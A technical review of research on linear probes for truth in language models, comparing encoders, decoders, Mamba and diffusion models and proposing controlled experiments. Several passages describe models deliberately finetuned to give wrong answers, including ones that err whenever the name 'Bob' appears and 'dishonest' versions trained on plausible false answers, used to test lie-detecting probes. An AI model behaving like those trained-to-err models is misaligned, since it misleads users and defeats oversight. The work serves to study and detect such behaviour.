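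The control used only one prompt on one easy sentiment dataset. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found that random directions in a DeBERTa model averaged 81% on Amazon reviews. MNLI training might matter much more on a dataset the control didn't cover, such as RTE, which, like MNLI, asks whether one text implies another.

Separate evidence from decoders suggests that a truth signal can develop without task finetuning. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) followed Pythia-6.9B, a base decoder, through pretraining. A linear classifier became steadily better at telling whether the surrounding text was true, and it kept improving after the model's memorisation levelled off.

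### T5 and UnifiedQA

T5 and UnifiedQA come close to a natural experiment on the effect of finetuning. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) built the main model in *UnifiedQA* by training the 11-billion-parameter T5 further on question answering, so the two share an architecture. Burns and colleagues also probed the encoder's last layer in both.

| Measure | T5 (%) | UnifiedQA (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
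|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 58.8 | 80.4 | 21.6 | 52% |
| CCS | 71.5 | 82.1 | 10.6 | 37% |
| PCA | 68.3 | 78.8 | 10.5 | 33% |
| Supervised ceiling | 84.6 | 89.8 | 5.2 | 34% |

Finetuning may have mostly made existing information easier to find. In T5, a probe trained with labels beat the model's own answers by 25.8 points, so a lot of information about the right answer wasn't reaching the output. In UnifiedQA, the gap was 9.4 points. CCS also came closer to the labeled probe's accuracy, trailing it by 13.1 points in T5 and 7.7 in UnifiedQA.

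The last column complicates this reading. The ceiling had the least room to rise, yet finetuning still removed a third of its errors, about the same share as for PCA. Some of that improvement could come from new information, but it could also come from information the model already had, now in a form the probe can detect. A linear probe fitted to 600 questions per dataset will miss anything that is faint or nonlinear.

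T5's weak answers are probably also partly due to format. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point out that T5 learns to write only the pieces missing from its input, which differs from answering a question. To make T0, they finetuned on many tasks a version of T5 that other researchers had trained further on ordinary text prediction. Average accuracy on Story Cloze, where the model picks the likelier of two endings, rose from 48% to 92%, although T0's training had included no story-completion tasks. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, it rose from 55% to 90%.

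T0 may have learned something useful about everyday events from the other commonsense questions in its training. But such a large jump on an unfamiliar task suggests that much of the benefit came from learning how to answer. This fits the T5 and UnifiedQA figures, in which the models' own answers improved most.

The T5 baseline may itself have been trained on labelled tasks. The original T5 project mixed such tasks into the pretraining of its released models, and the project's tasks included MNLI and four of the ten test datasets (RTE, QNLI, BoolQ and COPA). Burns and colleagues don't specify which T5 they used. If it was one of these models, the comparison measures the effect of additional question-answering training on a model that had already had some.

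### How finetuning moves the hidden states

Work on BERT suggests why finetuning might help CCS more than it helps a labelled probe. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) studied five models with 4 to 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The tasks were mostly grammatical, such as labelling parts of speech, and none involved truth.

Their method sorts the hidden states into clusters that each contain a single label and don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate all the labels. In the smallest BERT, the part-of-speech labels were spread over 3,936 clusters before finetuning and 20 afterwards.

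Finetuning also moved the representations of true and false answers further apart when they were already linearly separable. A probe trained with labels needs only this separability, at least to fit its training data. CCS and PCA don't use labels, so they depend on the difference between true and false answers being prominent. A wider gap could therefore help them a good deal while adding little to the accuracy of a supervised probe.

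The effect depended on how closely the finetuning task matched the test. Zhou and Srikumar took a 110-million-parameter BERT and tested it on 40 labels for the function of a preposition:

| Finetuning task | Labels that moved away from / towards their nearest neighbour | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | 40 / 0 | 89.6 |
| Preposition role, a related task | 27 / 13 | 88.5 |
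| Parts of speech | 0 / 40 | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech training made the test harder because it gives every preposition the same label. By analogy, finetuning on MNLI should help a truth probe when judging whether a statement is true resembles judging whether a text supports it. In other cases, it might have little effect or even make the probe worse. Nobody has shown this for MNLI, and the probes in the part-of-speech experiment were small neural networks rather than linear probes.

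Finetuning changed the upper layers most, which matters because Burns and colleagues probed last layers. Even in the upper layers, the labels largely kept their relative positions. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that finetuning adjusts the existing layout more than it replaces it.

They also found that the layouts of training examples and new examples became less similar after finetuning. A probe's results on a model's training data may therefore be a poor guide to how the probe would do on other data.

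### Which test questions had the models already seen?

Khashabi and colleagues list eight training datasets for UnifiedQA. Only BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, is also among the ten test datasets. But the questions and passages in QNLI, another test dataset, come from SQuAD, which is also a training dataset. The tasks are similar too, since QNLI involves judging whether a text contains the answer to a question, and one version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage can't answer.

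Burns and colleagues didn't expect the BoolQ overlap to matter much. That seems right for the models' own answers, because even a jump from guessing to perfect accuracy on BoolQ would add only 5 points to a ten-dataset average, and the gain was 21.6. The overlap could explain more of the rise in the supervised ceiling, which was only 5.2 points. If the ceiling on BoolQ alone rose from 65% to 90%, that would account for almost half of the increase.

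T0 is the clear case of contamination. Burns and colleagues say that its training covered every test dataset except RTE and included some of the examples they tested on. Sanh and colleagues list fewer of the test datasets. The standard T0 was trained on four of the ten (the two sentiment and two topic datasets), and the largest training mixture, used for T0++, added PIQA, BoolQ and COPA. Neither mixture includes Story Cloze or QNLI. By either account, T0 was trained on labels for a large part of the test.

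T0's scores look like those of a model that had learned the tasks directly. Its answers and the supervised probe were both 90.5% accurate, so a probe could reveal nothing beyond the output. Yet CCS reached only 77.6% and PCA 65.3%. Training directly on a task evidently doesn't guarantee that the right answer becomes the most prominent feature in the hidden states, at least in the decoder layer that Burns and colleagues probed.

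### What the averages hide

Fry and colleagues report results for each dataset separately. They used a smaller UnifiedQA, based on T5-Large with about 770 million parameters, along with a DeBERTa model and the decoder GPT-Neo. Each cell below gives the accuracy of CCS, the average accuracy of ten random directions, and the accuracy of a supervised probe, in that order.

| Dataset | UnifiedQA encoder (%) | UnifiedQA decoder (%) | DeBERTa (%) | GPT-Neo (%) |
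|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 92 / 79 / 93 | 93 / 72 / 92 | 96 / 81 / 96 | 62 / 55 / 82 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 94 / 73 / 95 | 94 / 64 / 94 | 95 / 81 / 95 | 60 / 64 / 88 |
| AG News (topic) | 53 / 52 / 95 | 59 / 58 / 96 | 50 / 65 / 94 | 53 / 55 / 95 |
| BoolQ (questions) | 52 / 60 / 89 | 98 / 63 / 99 | 66 / 71 / 83 | 51 / 54 / 58 |
| RTE (implication) | 52 / 54 / 71 | 72 / 58 / 77 | 81 / 66 / 89 | 51 / 52 / 56 |

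In UnifiedQA and DeBERTa, CCS nearly matches the supervised probe on sentiment. On AG News, CCS is at or near chance in most of the models, although the supervised probe reaches about 95% accuracy in all of them. The information is therefore present in the models, but finetuning did not make it easy for CCS to find. In DeBERTa, the failure on AG News is partly due to CCS itself, since PCA reaches 83% there.

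The 98% result on BoolQ in UnifiedQA's decoder is suspiciously high. In the original T5 paper, finetuned T5-Large scored 85.4% on BoolQ's test set, and the 11-billion-parameter version scored 91.2%. A probe on a T5-Large model is unlikely to do so much better on questions the model hasn't seen. The simplest explanation is that Fry and colleagues' sample included BoolQ training questions, whose answers UnifiedQA had partly memorised. One of their figures, for a smaller T5, does plot BoolQ's training set.

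The RTE scores raise a similar doubt about DeBERTa. A supervised probe reached 89% on RTE in DeBERTa and only 56% in GPT-Neo. MNLI training would help explain the difference, since RTE is almost the same task, but Fry and colleagues identify the model only as DeBERTa. Unless we know which version they used, we can't treat the difference as evidence about encoders in general.

### Is a sentiment label a kind of truth?

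"The sentiment of this review is positive" is a statement that can be true or false. Burns and colleagues note that CCS needs only two mutually exclusive answers. On this view, sentiment classification is as valid a test as any other task.

It also matters that CCS can't succeed just by recognising a positive review. Fry and colleagues show that its final prediction depends only on the difference between the two vectors in a contrast pair:

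$$\sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x^+)+b\big) > \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x^-)+b\big) \iff \theta^{\top}\big(\tilde\phi(x^+)-\tilde\phi(x^-)\big) > 0$$

Suppose the first number in each vector is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and the second is 1 if the answer fits the review and −1 if it doesn't. A positive review gives (1, 1) with the answer "positive" and (1, −1) with the answer "negative". The difference is (0, 2), so the review's sentiment cancels out and only the fit between review and answer remains.

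But fit can be much simpler than truth. A cheerful word might fit a cheerful text just because their moods match, much as the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seem to encode that a city and a country go together. A probe that tracked matching moods would do very well on IMDB and Amazon, but it wouldn't detect whether a statement like "Paris is in France" is true.

This shortcut is harder to use on AG News. In Burns and colleagues' version, the prompt lists two topics in random order and the text ends in "choice 1" or "choice 2", neither of which indicates a topic by itself. If Fry and colleagues used the same prompts, this may partly explain why CCS did so badly.

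The supervised ceiling has a different weakness. In the original study, logistic regression received both vectors in each pair and weighted them separately, so it could use information they shared, such as the review's sentiment, and ignore the candidate answer. A high ceiling on sentiment therefore shows that the model represents sentiment, but not necessarily that it represents one answer as true and the other as false.

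"Truth" is also a loose description of the labels in the other datasets, for different reasons. The better ending in Story Cloze is only more plausible, and the right answer in RTE depends on the text supplied. These probes are better described as predicting the right answer to the question in the prompt than as predicting truth. Most of the finetuning tasks in this section teach models to produce such answers.

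### Finetuning for true and false answers

More recent studies have finetuned models for factual accuracy itself. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used probes to choose the training data for three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model wrote about people, plots or medical terms, and another model split the text into single claims. A logistic regression probe on a middle layer then selected the claims to keep. The probe was trained on labels from an automatic checker, which compared claims with reference documents.

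Finetuning on the claims the probe kept made the models more accurate. When Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30% to 77%. Training on claims from the reference documents gave 55%, and filtering the model's own claims with the checker gave 70%, even though the checker had supplied the probe's labels.

Half of the improvement had little to do with the probe, since keeping claims at random already raised the score to 53%. The answers were then much shorter, and the model declined to answer more often. The rest of the improvement fits the idea that finetuning can bring out information the hidden states already contain. However, these scores measure what the model wrote, so we can't tell from them whether a truth probe would work better after the finetuning.

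*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compared probes before and after finetuning. The study used five decoder models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and finetuned two versions of each, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. In the original models, a linear probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. After finetuning, a probe separated the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of almost exactly 1, in most cases within the first three layers.

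The probe was now comparing hidden states from two different models, so the apparently huge improvement in a truth direction could come from detecting which model had produced them. Zolfaghari tested this by finetuning two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe told those apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions barely overlap. The argument is weak because each pair of finetuned models may have its own fingerprint, so the one between the honest and dishonest versions may not resemble the one between the two controls.

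Tests on new questions gave conflicting results. In four of the five models, a probe trained on questions about common misconceptions reached an AUROC above 0.99 on school and university exam questions. Either a general honesty signal or a fingerprint that distinguishes the two models would explain that result. But when Zolfaghari reworded the misconception questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which neither explanation predicts. A cleaner test would run correct and incorrect answers through the same finetuned model, so that a probe couldn't succeed by telling two models apart.

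## Do encoders and decoders still differ when other things are held equal?

A fair test of architecture would compare an encoder and a decoder of the same size, trained on the same text and probed the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the truth of ordinary statements. The closest evidence comes from a CCS study of harmful statements, an experiment with a made-up logical language, and two collections of matched models that researchers have finetuned but not probed for truth.

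### Harmful and safe statements in 16 models

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (presented at the AAAI conference in 2026), ran CCS on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The encoders were versions of DeBERTa, the decoders came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and the encoder-decoders were assembled from BERT. The study tested whether the models' hidden states separate harmful statements from safe ones, and whether the probe's scores stay consistent between a claim and its opposite.

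The researchers built two main datasets of about 620 pairs each. The first mixes negations with independent statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." The second relies on negation. The word "not" appears in about half of its harmful statements and half of its safe ones, so the word alone doesn't predict the label.

A control dataset replaces "not" with the meaningless token "ttt". For example, "Women are not suited for leadership roles" becomes "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles", which keeps its harmful label but no longer makes a clearly harmful claim. A probe that depends on the negation should do worse on this version, while a probe that only picks up hostile vocabulary should do about as well.

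As in standard CCS, each statement appears once with "Yes" at the end and once with "No". Write $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ for the probe's scores on the two versions of the safe statement, and $p(\bar x^+)$ and $p(\bar x^-)$ for the harmful one. Besides accuracy, Sadiekh and colleagues compute two measures from these four scores. The first is polar consistency:

$$PC = \tfrac12\Big[\big(p(x^+)-p(\bar x^-)\big)^2+\big(p(x^-)-p(\bar x^+)\big)^2\Big]\cdot \text{sign}(\Delta_1)\cdot\text{sign}(\Delta_2)$$

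$$\Delta_1=p(x^+)-p(\bar x^+),\qquad \Delta_2=p(\bar x^-)-p(x^-)$$

Agreeing with a safe statement should get about the same score as rejecting its harmful opposite, so the ideal value is close to zero. PC turns negative when the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The second measure, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

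$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+)+p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-)$$

Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.11 and 0.89. Both squared differences in PC are 0.03², or 0.0009, and both signs are positive, so PC is about 0.001. CI is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17. If the scores were instead 0.74 and 0.26 for the safe statement and 0.84 and 0.46 for the harmful one, PC would be −0.21 and CI would be 0.74.

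In the seven models with at least 2 billion parameters, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. The two main datasets differed by only 0.030 in PC and 0.073 in CI, so the scores in these larger models seem to depend more on negation than on how a pair is phrased.

Instruction-tuned models and models trained to recognise harm, such as Llama Guard 2, had higher accuracy and lower CI than base models. Encoders and decoders had similar medians, differing by 0.009 in accuracy, 0.016 in PC and 0.023 in CI, but the encoders' scores varied less. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the signal is about equally strong in both architectures, and suggest that encoders' scores vary less because their attention runs in both directions.

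### Why similar medians don't show equivalence

The comparison of architectures almost certainly leaves out every large model. It uses 102 encoder layers and 102 decoder layers per dataset. The three DeBERTa models and the encoder halves of the three BERT-based models have exactly 102 layers in total, counting the input embeddings as a layer. The three small GPT models and the three decoder halves also add up to 102. The Llama and Gemma models have 239 layers in total, so they can't be part of either group.

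CCS performed poorly on these small models. On the two main datasets, only 19% of their layers reached an accuracy of 0.625 and 1.6% reached 0.75, compared with 52.4% and 28% of layers in the large models. If either architecture had a median of 0.625, half of its layers, or a quarter of all the small-model layers, would reach that level. Only 19% do, so both medians must be lower. When both architectures score little better than guessing, their medians will be similar whether or not the models are alike.

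PC and CI don't resolve this. A probe that gives 0.5 to all four texts has learned nothing, but its PC is 0, the ideal value. Its CI is 0.5, not far above the median of 0.410 among large-model layers with at least 75% accuracy. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on any one of the three measures. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, a talk on the study, Agarwal (2025) described some layers as having no preference between harmful and safe statements, and others as agreeing or disagreeing with both.

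The encoders' lower variation could also reflect poor accuracy, because accuracies that rarely rise far above 0.5 have little room to vary. According to the appendix, the encoders' best accuracies were generally lower. One exception is a DeBERTa finetuned to detect hate speech, which separated the statements well in some layers. But its hidden states showed much the same pattern with "ttt" as with "not", as one would expect from a model that detects hostile words and is largely insensitive to negation.

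Sadiekh and colleagues also probed the two architectures at different tokens, the first in encoders and the last in decoders. BERT's developers warned that an encoder's first token may summarize the text poorly before finetuning, and two of the three DeBERTa models had not been finetuned. A better choice of token might have raised the encoders' scores. Another problem is that the three decoder halves, which make up 38% of the decoder group's layers, were probably converted from encoders, since BERT has no decoder.

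Finally, the labels record whether a statement is harmful, not whether it is true. Many of the harmful statements are also false, but some, such as "Men should not show vulnerability", are value judgments. A probe could separate harmful from harmless statements by tone or social acceptability without detecting truth. The better scores of finetuned models are also limited as evidence about truth, because training on hate speech or safety labels teaches a model the same distinction the probe is tested on. Training on MNLI may have had a similar effect on the encoders in the original CCS study.

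### The same logic text, read in two ways

An older experiment controlled the training much more tightly. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". For example, $((\neg T)\lor F)\lor(\neg T)$ is false because "not true" is false, so every part joined by "or" is false.

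They trained a left-to-right model in the style of GPT-2 (86.8 million parameters) and a masked model in the style of RoBERTa (87.0 million) from scratch on the same text. Each line of the text equated two formulas with the same value, as in $(T\land F)=(F\lor F)$. No line stated directly that a formula equals T or F.

The probes took the hidden states for two new formulas and predicted whether both had the same value. The simple probe used the last token for the left-to-right model, and the average over all tokens and a learned mixture of layers for the masked model. A second probe learned how much weight to give each token. Wu and colleagues also tested the models' own answers by having them complete lines such as "formula = (T ∧ ?)", where the right symbol is T if the formula is true and F if it is false.

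| Test | Left-to-right model (%) | Masked model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 50.1 |
| Probe with learned token weights | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Model's own answers | 97.0 | 95.4 |

The masked model's own answers were almost as good as the other model's, so information about truth must have been available somewhere during its computation, but in a form that the simple probe couldn't detect. Adding more linear layers to the second probe raised its accuracy on the masked model to 83.4%. Neither probe did better than chance on untrained models, so the extra capacity alone wasn't enough to solve the task.

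The gap may come from what each model has to store. A left-to-right model needs the first formula's value when it reaches the equals sign, so it plausibly computes that value by the formula's last token. A masked model can compute the value at the masked symbol itself, using the whole line. The probing inputs contained each formula alone, with no equals sign or masked symbol, so the masked model may not have computed the value at all.

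In a second version of the language, some negations also flip the value of symbols elsewhere in the formula. Here the masked model's accuracy fell to 50.4%, and neither probe did better than chance on it. The left-to-right model still answered correctly 91.1% of the time, and the simple probe reached 79.9% on it. In the first language, a probe accuracy of about 50% on the masked model meant that the probe had missed something the model could use, but in the second there was apparently nothing to find.

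The training text mattered as much as the architecture. Whenever the line $a=b$ appeared, Wu and colleagues also included $a=a$, $b=b$ and $b=a$. Without these additions, the simple probe's accuracy on the left-to-right model fell from 98.8% to 50.5%.

These were tiny models of an artificial language, and the difference didn't show up in the study's one test on English. In that test, probes had to detect whether replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" changes what a sentence means, as it can after a verb like "wants". On sentences designed to block an obvious shortcut, probes scored 50.4% on GPT-2-XL and 51.0% on BERT-large, both too close to chance to show which model is better.

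### Matched models trained on ordinary text

Two collections of models from 2025 apply the same kind of control to natural language. Weller and colleagues built the first, Ettin, from pairs of encoders and decoders. Its configurations cover six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, although they count five pairs in the paper's text. The models in a pair have the same number of layers and the same vector length, and they train on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in their attention and their training task (predicting masked words or the next token).

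After finetuning on MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2%, while a decoder more than twice its size scored 88.2%. Encoders were also better at retrieving relevant passages. Decoders were better on average at generating or continuing text, but there were exceptions. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6% and the decoder 33.6%. Weller and colleagues then trained models of each type on the other type's task for up to 50 billion more tokens, but these models still generally did worse than models trained for that task from the start.

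*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two training tasks in 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order. The standard training run covered 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of Ettin's. Masked training gave better results on sentence classification and question answering, while next-token training did as well or better at labelling individual words. Next-token training was also ahead early on, but masked training usually caught up.

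Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computing, the best results came from starting with next-token prediction and then switching to masked-word prediction. In a separate test, a finished next-token model gained more from additional masked training than a finished masked model did. This seems to conflict with Ettin's results on converted models. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training. A next-token model learns from every token, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones, so next-token training has an advantage when data is limited.

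Neither study shows how well a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones. The MNLI and retrieval scores come from models after finetuning, which changes the hidden states. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also switched every model to two-way attention for finetuning, including those trained to read from left to right. These scores measure how well each kind of training prepares a model for finetuning, whereas a truth probe measures what can be read from the hidden states without changing the model's weights.

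### How to run the missing experiment

Neither team tested truth probes on its models, and no later study appears to have done so. Both teams released their models, so the experiment wouldn't require training new ones.

There is some reason to expect encoders and decoders to differ. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly, because recognising a false statement helped it predict the statements that followed. A left-to-right model can benefit from storing this information by the end of a statement, where later tokens can use it. A masked model could also benefit from recognising unreliable text, but it can use evidence from both sides of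 a hidden word, so it doesn't need to store a summary at any particular token.

The experiment could start with simple statements about cities and countries, in both plain and negated form. Both models in a pair must have learned the facts, which limits the choice of statements, since even Ettin's largest decoder scores only 29.3% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Researchers could test the encoder by hiding the country in "The city of Paris is in France." and the decoder by asking it to continue "The city of Paris is in", then keep only the cities that both models get right.

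The probes should use the same token positions in both models. At each layer, they could use the full stop, the average over all tokens, and a weighted average learned from the training statements. They could also use the first token as a check. Every statement in the dataset begins with the same word, and a decoder's first hidden state can't reflect anything that comes later, so a probe on that token should score exactly 50% on a balanced set. A higher score would indicate a mistake in the setup. In the encoder, the first token's hidden state could contain information about the rest of the statement.

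Logistic regression and difference-of-means probes would show how much truth-related information is linearly readable, and CCS would show whether it is prominent enough to find without labels. Each probe should be trained on some topics and tested on others, with the layer chosen on separate data. Untrained copies of the models and a classifier given only the words would provide baselines.

If the labelled probes did equally well in both models but CCS worked only in the decoder, the models would differ in how prominently they represent truth. If probes on the encoder did badly when they read only the full stop but well with learned token weights, the result would resemble the one from the logic language, and a study that read a single token would have underestimated the encoder. A gap that remained across all tokens and layers would be better evidence of a real difference in what linear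 probes can find.

Even then, the cause of any difference would be uncertain, because the models in each pair differ in both attention and training task. These are hard to separate, since a model with ordinary two-way attention could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it. Ettin's intermediate versions, saved every 8.5 billion tokens, could at least show whether probes begin to detect truth at the same stage of training in both. The results would also cover only models of up to 1 billion parameters, well below the size of most decoders that researchers now probe.

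### Models without attention

Encoders and decoders are both transformers, which are built around attention. Mamba, like a decoder, processes text from left to right, but it updates a fixed-size state at each step instead of attending to all the earlier tokens. Comparing Mamba with a decoder therefore tests whether truth probes depend on attention.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text collection. They finetuned a separate copy of each model on each of eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions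 with "Bob". The scores below are average AUROCs on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so 1 means that the probe's outputs match Alice's correct answers and 0 means that they match Bob's.

| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCS fitted to Alice and Bob prompts together | 0.54 | 0.54 |

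The probes worked about as well in Mamba as in the transformer. The study also lists a much larger gap for logistic regression on contrast pairs, 0.76 for Mamba against 0.52 for the transformer, but the 0.52 is probably a copying error. The transformer's scores on the eleven tasks average 0.71, and 0.52 is its score on the last task alone. The other differences are small, and a single pair of models isn't enough to say that Mamba is easier to probe.

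The two models also shared some failures. In both, CCS was close to chance when applied to Alice and Bob at once, and most probes scored around 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. Mamba did poorly at modular addition even with "Alice" in the prompt, so there may have been little for a probe to find. The correct answers were also labels from the finetuning, so the result is weaker evidence about truth in a model without such training. Paulo and colleagues tested a second recurrent design, RWKV, but only by steering its behaviour and reading its intermediate predictions of the next token.

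The choice of vector to probe may matter more in Mamba than in a transformer. Paulo and colleagues used the hidden state that each layer passes to the next, which is the closest match to a transformer's. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested the raw recurrent state at the end of the text in a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Probes on that state learned only to predict the most common label. The tasks weren't about truth, but the result suggests that a poor score from the recurrent state is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

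Other information can be harder to read in Mamba. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) probed for the location of an answer within the prompt. On one retrieval task, the best layer of GPT-Neo-1.3B reached 89.7%, compared with 59.0% for a Mamba of similar size. Truth probes might have the same problem when a statement's truth depends on a detail far back in a long document. Short factual questions don't test for this.

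### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over many steps. It can use words on both sides of a gap, as an encoder does, and still generate whole answers like a decoder. Researchers training a probe on it have to choose a step as well as a layer and a token, because the hidden states change as the text is filled in.

*Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how much the step can matter. Linear probes trained to detect major translation errors from the hidden states of LLaDA, a diffusion model, had an AUROC of 0.659 with 10% of the text masked, but only 0.523 with 90% masked. A small neural network did better at both levels, with 0.737 and 0.568, so some of the information wasn't linearly readable. Because a translation error is a mismatch between two texts, detecting one is closer to judging textual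 support than factual truth.

Linear probes can do much better on easier properties, such as sentiment. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that sentiment probes peaked at 98.2% in Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, and at 83% to 85% in two models with 124 million parameters. Dream also differed from the smaller models in architecture and training, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

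Most work on falsehood in diffusion models so far aims to detect errors in the model's own answers. *DynHD* (2026) argues that signs of these errors appear throughout the process of filling in the text, and tracks how the model's uncertainty changes from step to step. *TRE* (2026) warns that detectors designed for left-to-right models may work less well on diffusion models. None of these studies trained a probe on true and false statements. Dream has the same architecture as Qwen2, a family of ordinary decoders, so the two would be a natural pair to compare first. Researchers would need to check whether the last token, the usual choice for probing, is still suitable, because *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that models trained by diffusion from the start favour recent tokens less than left-to-right models do.

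## Does truth look the same in decoder models of different sizes and families?

Researchers have compared truth directions across ordinary decoder models far more often than across architectures. In most of the decoders they have tried, a probe trained on labelled statements can separate simple true statements from false ones. The models differ more in how well this separation generalizes. A direction learned from one kind of statement may fail on another, especially when only one kind contains the word "not".

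### Three sizes of Llama 2

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built one of the first truth probes for decoders in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They used OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, both from Meta, and statements such as "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg." Their probe was a small neural network, which can draw a curved boundary between true and false statements. Its success therefore shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that they represent truth along a single direction.

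Marks and Tegmark looked for a single truth direction in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They found some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements confusing, so they wrote simpler ones from fixed templates. They trained each probe on one or two templates and tested it on the others and on three messier collections from earlier studies. The probes transferred better in the two larger models than in the smallest.

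For statements comparing two numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states grouped by surface features, such as whether a statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. This would be expected if the model mainly represented whether the first number was bigger, since that makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. In the 70-billion model, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both kinds of comparison.

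Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties of a text, and that something similar may happen from layer to layer within one model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions then became perpendicular and finally aligned in later layers.

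A probe could also do well by detecting how probable a text is, since true sentences are often more predictable. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95 in the largest model). They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as negated city statements (−0.63). The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The truth probes must therefore have used something more than probability.

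The largest model wasn't always the easiest to probe. The two smaller models gathered information about a statement at its final full stop, but the 70-billion-parameter model did so for city statements but not for Spanish vocabulary. Difference-of-means probes trained on plain and negated city statements also did poorly in the largest model, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain. A token or training set that works well at one size may therefore need checking again at another, even within a single family.

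### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark note that CCS probes have similar problems, especially in decoders. These failures raised the possibility that the probes had learned something that only happened to match truth in their training statements.

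Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation based on two directions. The first, $t_G$, separates true from false in both plain and negated statements. The second, $t_P$, also separates them, but it points the opposite way when a statement contains "not". A simplified version, which centres plain and negated statements separately and ignores all other variation, is

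$$h = \tau\,(t_G + p\,t_P)$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements points along $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a negated statement is then

$$(t_G + t_P)^{\top}\,\tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

The result depends on which vector is longer. If $t_G$ has length 2 and $t_P$ has length 1, true negated statements score 3 and false ones score −3, so the probe classifies them correctly. If the lengths are swapped, the scores change sign and the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If the lengths are equal, every negated statement scores 0, so the probe can't separate true ones from false ones.

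A possible remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, so that $t_P$ cancels out of the average and the probe points along the general direction, $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier around this direction and tested it on true and false statements, both plain and negated.

They found the two directions in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, Llama 2 13B, and both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Another version of the abstract adds Mistral-7B. All of these models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the result is "universal" is based on models from several developers but a fairly narrow range of sizes.

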